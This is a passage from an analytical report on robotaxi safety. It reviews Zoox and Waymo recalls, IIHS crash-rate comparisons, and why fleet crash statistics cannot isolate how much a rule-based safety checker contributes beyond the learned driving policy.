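The 2026 recall followed an incident in Las Vegas on 20 June. An empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software in all 105 recalled vehicles might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox left the cause field blank in both the version NHTSA received on 8 July and this version of 16 July. It released new software on 15 July.

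We can explain this incident in at least three ways. The smoke may have blinded both the main system and the checker, which would be a shared cause like the fog in the earlier calculation. The checker may have ordered the hard braking after the main system had driven in. Or the checker may have worked correctly and had no reason to intervene, because smoke is not an obstacle and there were no cones. The filings don't show which explanation is right, so the recall is not evidence for or against the checker.

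The earlier recalls raise the same difficulty:

- *Needless braking (March 2025).* Zoox told the regulator that its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard". NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes a contribution to four collisions to the cars, three of them with injuries. An oversensitive collision checker would behave like this, but so would an overcautious policy.
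- *A wrong prediction (1 May 2025).* Another car crept out of a driveway and stopped. The robotaxi was too confident that it would keep moving, planned its path accordingly and hit it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) limits the problem to speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h). A checker that allowed for both possibilities should have objected to the plan. Zoox doesn't explain whether the checker was running, shared the prediction or acted too late.
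- *A person on the ground (22 May 2025).* An e-scooter rider hit a stationary robotaxi and fell beside it, and the car then began to move. It didn't touch the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox mentions a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but that system responds after a collision and is not the collision checker.
- *Crossing lane lines (December 2025).* Zoox found 62 cases near junctions in which its cars crossed a line unnecessarily, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic. The causes listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) include mislabelled parked cars and sudden changes of route. No collision followed, so a layer that checks only for collisions might have had no reason to intervene.

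Hard braking has also hurt people inside the test cars. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes a TechCrunch investigation of workplace safety records, which listed at least 24 injuries among Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Zoox drivers reported in July 2026 that the cars still braked hard for things that weren't there. These accounts confirm that false alarms can injure people, but again don't identify which component triggered the braking.

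### What crash records can show

The best independent evidence about a whole fleet comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to the end of 2024. Self-driving companies must report many minor bumps that people never report to the police, so the researchers read the description of each incident and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported. Across all companies, they kept 159 of the 736 crashes that happened on public roads while the automation was driving.

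Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles. This is 68% below the human rate of roughly 4 per million. With random variation in a count of 64, the reduction could be between about 59% and 75%, not counting any error in judging the descriptions. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

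Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The second figure suggests that Waymo's cars don't regularly cause rear-end crashes by braking needlessly, though they may still sometimes brake needlessly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports Waymo's own estimate, based on data through the end of 2025, that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers.

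No comparable figures exist for the other fleets. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage in enough detail. The Next Web reports 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026. Dividing that count by 3 million miles would give a misleading crash rate, because the count includes both minor bumps and serious crashes, and the two figures may cover different periods and vehicles.

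A low crash rate also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in unusual situations. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they could enter closed motorway lanes and mishandle junctions where an officer was directing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California had just barred them from its freeways. Federal investigators were also examining why nearly 3,000 cars might still pass stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that a car had earlier driven into a flooded road.

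Waymo says its validation layer checks traffic law, but the layer either failed to prevent these mistakes or was not designed to. It may lack the relevant rule, or it may have relied on the policy's incorrect estimate that a lane was open. Waymo reported no collisions from the closed lanes, so crash statistics alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Why crash rates can't credit the layer or the reward

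The IIHS result applies to everything that affects a Waymo journey, including the sensors, the maps, the choice of roads and the policy. The same crash rate could come from very different combinations of policy and layer:

| | Crashes per million miles without the layer | Share the layer prevents | Crashes per million miles with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy, idle layer | 1.3 | 0% | 1.3 |
| Weaker policy, effective layer | 13 | 90% | 1.3 |

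Removing the layer would change nothing in one of these fleets and would make crashes ten times as frequent in the other. The IIHS data may also predate the layer, since they end a year before Waymo's December 2025 post and neither of Waymo's posts gives the date the layer began running on its cars.

A developer could separate the safety layer's contribution from the learned policy's by publishing how often the layer intervenes and what would probably have happened otherwise. Suppose it intervenes 100 times per million miles, and simulations of the rejected plans end in a crash in 12 cases. The layer would then have prevented about 12 crashes, and the other 88 interventions may have been unnecessary. The estimate would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers react, because the car never carried out the rejected plans. Simulation would still be safer than switching the layer off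 on a public road.

None of the accounts from Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, GM, Torc or Nvidia discussed here includes data on how often the check intervenes or how the vehicle performs without it. The developers probably have such data, because they need it to adjust their checks. The accounts show that the developers think a check is worth having, but not how much safer it makes their vehicles.
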